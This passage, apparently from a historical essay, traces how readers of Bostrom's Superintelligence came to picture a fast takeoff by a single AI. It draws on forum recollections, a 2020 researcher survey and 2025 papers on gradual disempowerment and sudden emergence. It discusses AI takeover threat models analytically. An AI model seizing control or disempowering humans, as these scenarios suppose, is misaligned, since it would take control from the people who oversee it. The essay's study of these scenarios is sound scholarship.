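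It then says that "you'd still expect a fast takeoff" in that case, unless the abilities needed for further improvement hit a bottleneck. This exception is quite large: if a tenth of AI research consists of waiting for experiments to finish, speeding up everything else without limit makes the research at most ten times faster.

The phrase "fast takeoff" is also evidence of how people read the book. A few paragraphs earlier, the same person had accepted a summary in which the takeoff probably takes up to a few years, which would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. Perhaps they were using "fast" loosely. But a reader who saw only the later sentence would think Bostrom had argued for a takeoff lasting hours or days, and this may be how the simpler picture spread among people who knew the book well.

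The reply is more careful about whether a single AI would take over. It gives the example of a company whose employees can drink a potion that makes them work ten times faster, and predicts that the company would take over the world unless the potion leaked or somebody sold it to a rival. It describes this as essentially the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson, so its author knew that the conclusion depended on whether improvements spread.

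A draft of the reply also described *Superintelligence* as effective altruist orthodoxy. When a commenter asked whether the book had that status, the author agreed that it didn't and changed the wording. The two members of the movement seem to have differed at first over whether the book was orthodox.

Some readers later remembered Superintelligence differently. In one online discussion, a participant thought Bostrom had spent one chapter on multipolar outcomes and the rest of the book on worlds where a single team wins. Another participant, who had listened to the audiobook, didn't recall any argument that the second-placed laboratory would be far behind, although chapter 5 is largely about how far behind it would be. This listener also didn't recall the book relying on a discontinuity, but did remember an argument that progress would be extremely fast once AI could do everything people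 can.

One reader estimated that, immediately after finishing *Superintelligence*, they would have given about a 50% chance to a takeoff of under six months happening this century. Their estimate had fallen to between 10% and 30% by the time they heard Garfinkel's interview, and to between 5% and 20% afterwards. This is better evidence than a general impression of what everybody thought, because the reader names the book as the source of a fairly strong belief in rapid takeoff. But it is still one person's memory, and "under six months" includes takeoffs that Bostrom would call moderate, such as one lasting five months.

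### Vinding's complaint about a quick step

Magnus Vinding, who writes about how to reduce future suffering, makes a related complaint in the essay *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* He sometimes gets the impression that people take "a rather quick step" from the premise that AI will dominate the future to the conclusion that the best way to prevent bad outcomes is technical work on the risks of a fast takeoff.

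Vinding thinks this step overlooks several possibilities. AI could take many decades, or even centuries, to become dominant. Even very fast growth could be spread across an economy of machines, with no single system ahead of the others. And even if AI is going to dominate, people might influence the result more by improving institutions and values, or by saving money until they know more, than by working directly on AI.

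He worries that if people keep telling the same story and using terms such as "takeoff" that belong to it, they may come to think of it first and treat it as the normal case without ever deciding that it is likely. He doesn't claim that the quick step is the most common view, or that its conclusion is necessarily unreasonable, and he says that his main points probably don't contradict anything that people working on AI risk explicitly endorse.

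People could plausibly absorb an assumption this way, and it would help explain why Garfinkel and Daniel remember the same period so differently. A researcher might believe that a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one and still work only on the fast one. But this explanation is very hard to test, because researchers who follow Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice may work on fast takeoffs without thinking them likely, so their choice of topic doesn't reveal what they expect. Vinding doesn't quote anybody who takes the quick step or say which text they got it from, so his essay is another recollection, though a careful one.

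### The 2020 survey

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers which kinds of existential catastrophe they found most likely. The survey went out in August 2020 to people at organisations including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and AI Impacts, and 75 replied.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey offered respondents five scenarios and the option to choose "other". It described one scenario, called "Superintelligence", as involving "A single AI system with goals that are hostile to humanity" and a quick rise. Two more scenarios came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, and the other two were about war and misuse.

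The scenario's name and description are better evidence of what readers took from the book than the answers are. Three researchers used the title of Bostrom's book as a label for one scenario in it, the quick rise of a single AI, and apparently expected 135 specialists to recognise the title. The description is a reasonable summary of the book's central argument, except for the word "hostile", since Bostrom's AI could simply be indifferent to people.

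The respondents didn't give that scenario most of the probability. Assuming AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, they assigned 26% to war and misuse together and 25% to "other", which leaves about 49% for the "Superintelligence" scenario and Christiano's two scenarios combined. A few people who chose "other" described variations on these three, so their combined share may be a little higher. If a fast takeoff by a single AI had once been the standard expectation, it no longer was by the summer of 2020.

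These figures are conditional on a catastrophe, so they don't estimate how likely a fast takeoff is. Suppose a researcher thinks that a fast takeoff by one AI has a 10% chance of happening and would lead to catastrophe half the time, while anything else would lead to catastrophe 5% of the time. The fast case then contributes 5 percentage points of risk and everything else contributes 4.5, so this researcher should give the fast case 53% in the survey.

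One of the people who ran the survey advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", particularly because the scenarios overlapped. The survey is also limited as evidence about earlier years, because it came a month after 80,000 Hours released Garfinkel's interview and two years after Christiano's post. In a comment under *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*, Lempel wrote that he expected most listeners to absorb whatever they heard on the show without reading further. If he was right, some people's idea of the classic arguments after July 2020 came from a critic's description, and their answers about what Bostrom assumed would tell us very little about Bostrom's own readers.

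### How later authors describe the earlier view

By 2025, researchers working on other scenarios could treat the older picture of a sudden AI takeover as common knowledge. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and governments through many small improvements in AI. All three serve people partly because they need people to work, vote and take part, and they will have less reason to do so as AI takes over those roles. The abstract contrasts this with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers commonly discuss, but doesn't name a text that predicts one.

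In the abstract of *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues write that most safety research has focused on protecting individual AI systems, and that this focus assumes a single, monolithic general AI will eventually emerge. The abstract doesn't attribute that assumption to any text. They want researchers to take seriously the possibility that general ability will first appear in groups of more limited agents with complementary skills. Drexler had made a similar proposal six years earlier.

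These descriptions don't show that Bostrom or Yudkowsky held the view. Both papers describe what a field has concentrated on, and those fields had been growing for a decade since *Superintelligence*. Inferring a field's assumptions from its methods is also doubtful, because a laboratory can test its own AI without expecting to build the only one. The two papers do show that the simpler picture was familiar enough by then for authors to define their own work against it in a sentence.

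Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AI might work, defends something close to the old scenario in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He describes a small team building a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, in a world much like the present one. He argues that human intelligence has a fairly simple core, which researchers haven't yet discovered and which large language models lack. Once somebody finds it, he argues, it will take very little further research to get from an AI that looks irrelevant to one that far surpasses people. Byrnes doesn't think such a fast jump would require an AI to rewrite itself.

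Byrnes argues explicitly for sudden emergence, and Garfinkel had found almost no such arguments in the classic texts. Byrnes's argument resembles Bostrom's case of a single missing insight, but Bostrom presented that case as a possibility, whereas Byrnes expects something like it. The argument dates from 2025, so it can't show what Bostrom's 2014 book assumed.

Byrnes also recalls that such scenarios were common a decade or two earlier, and says that most AI safety researchers now consider them extremely unlikely or already refuted. He names Yudkowsky as their main advocate. That description fits Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter better than it fits *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he allowed that the explosion might take years.
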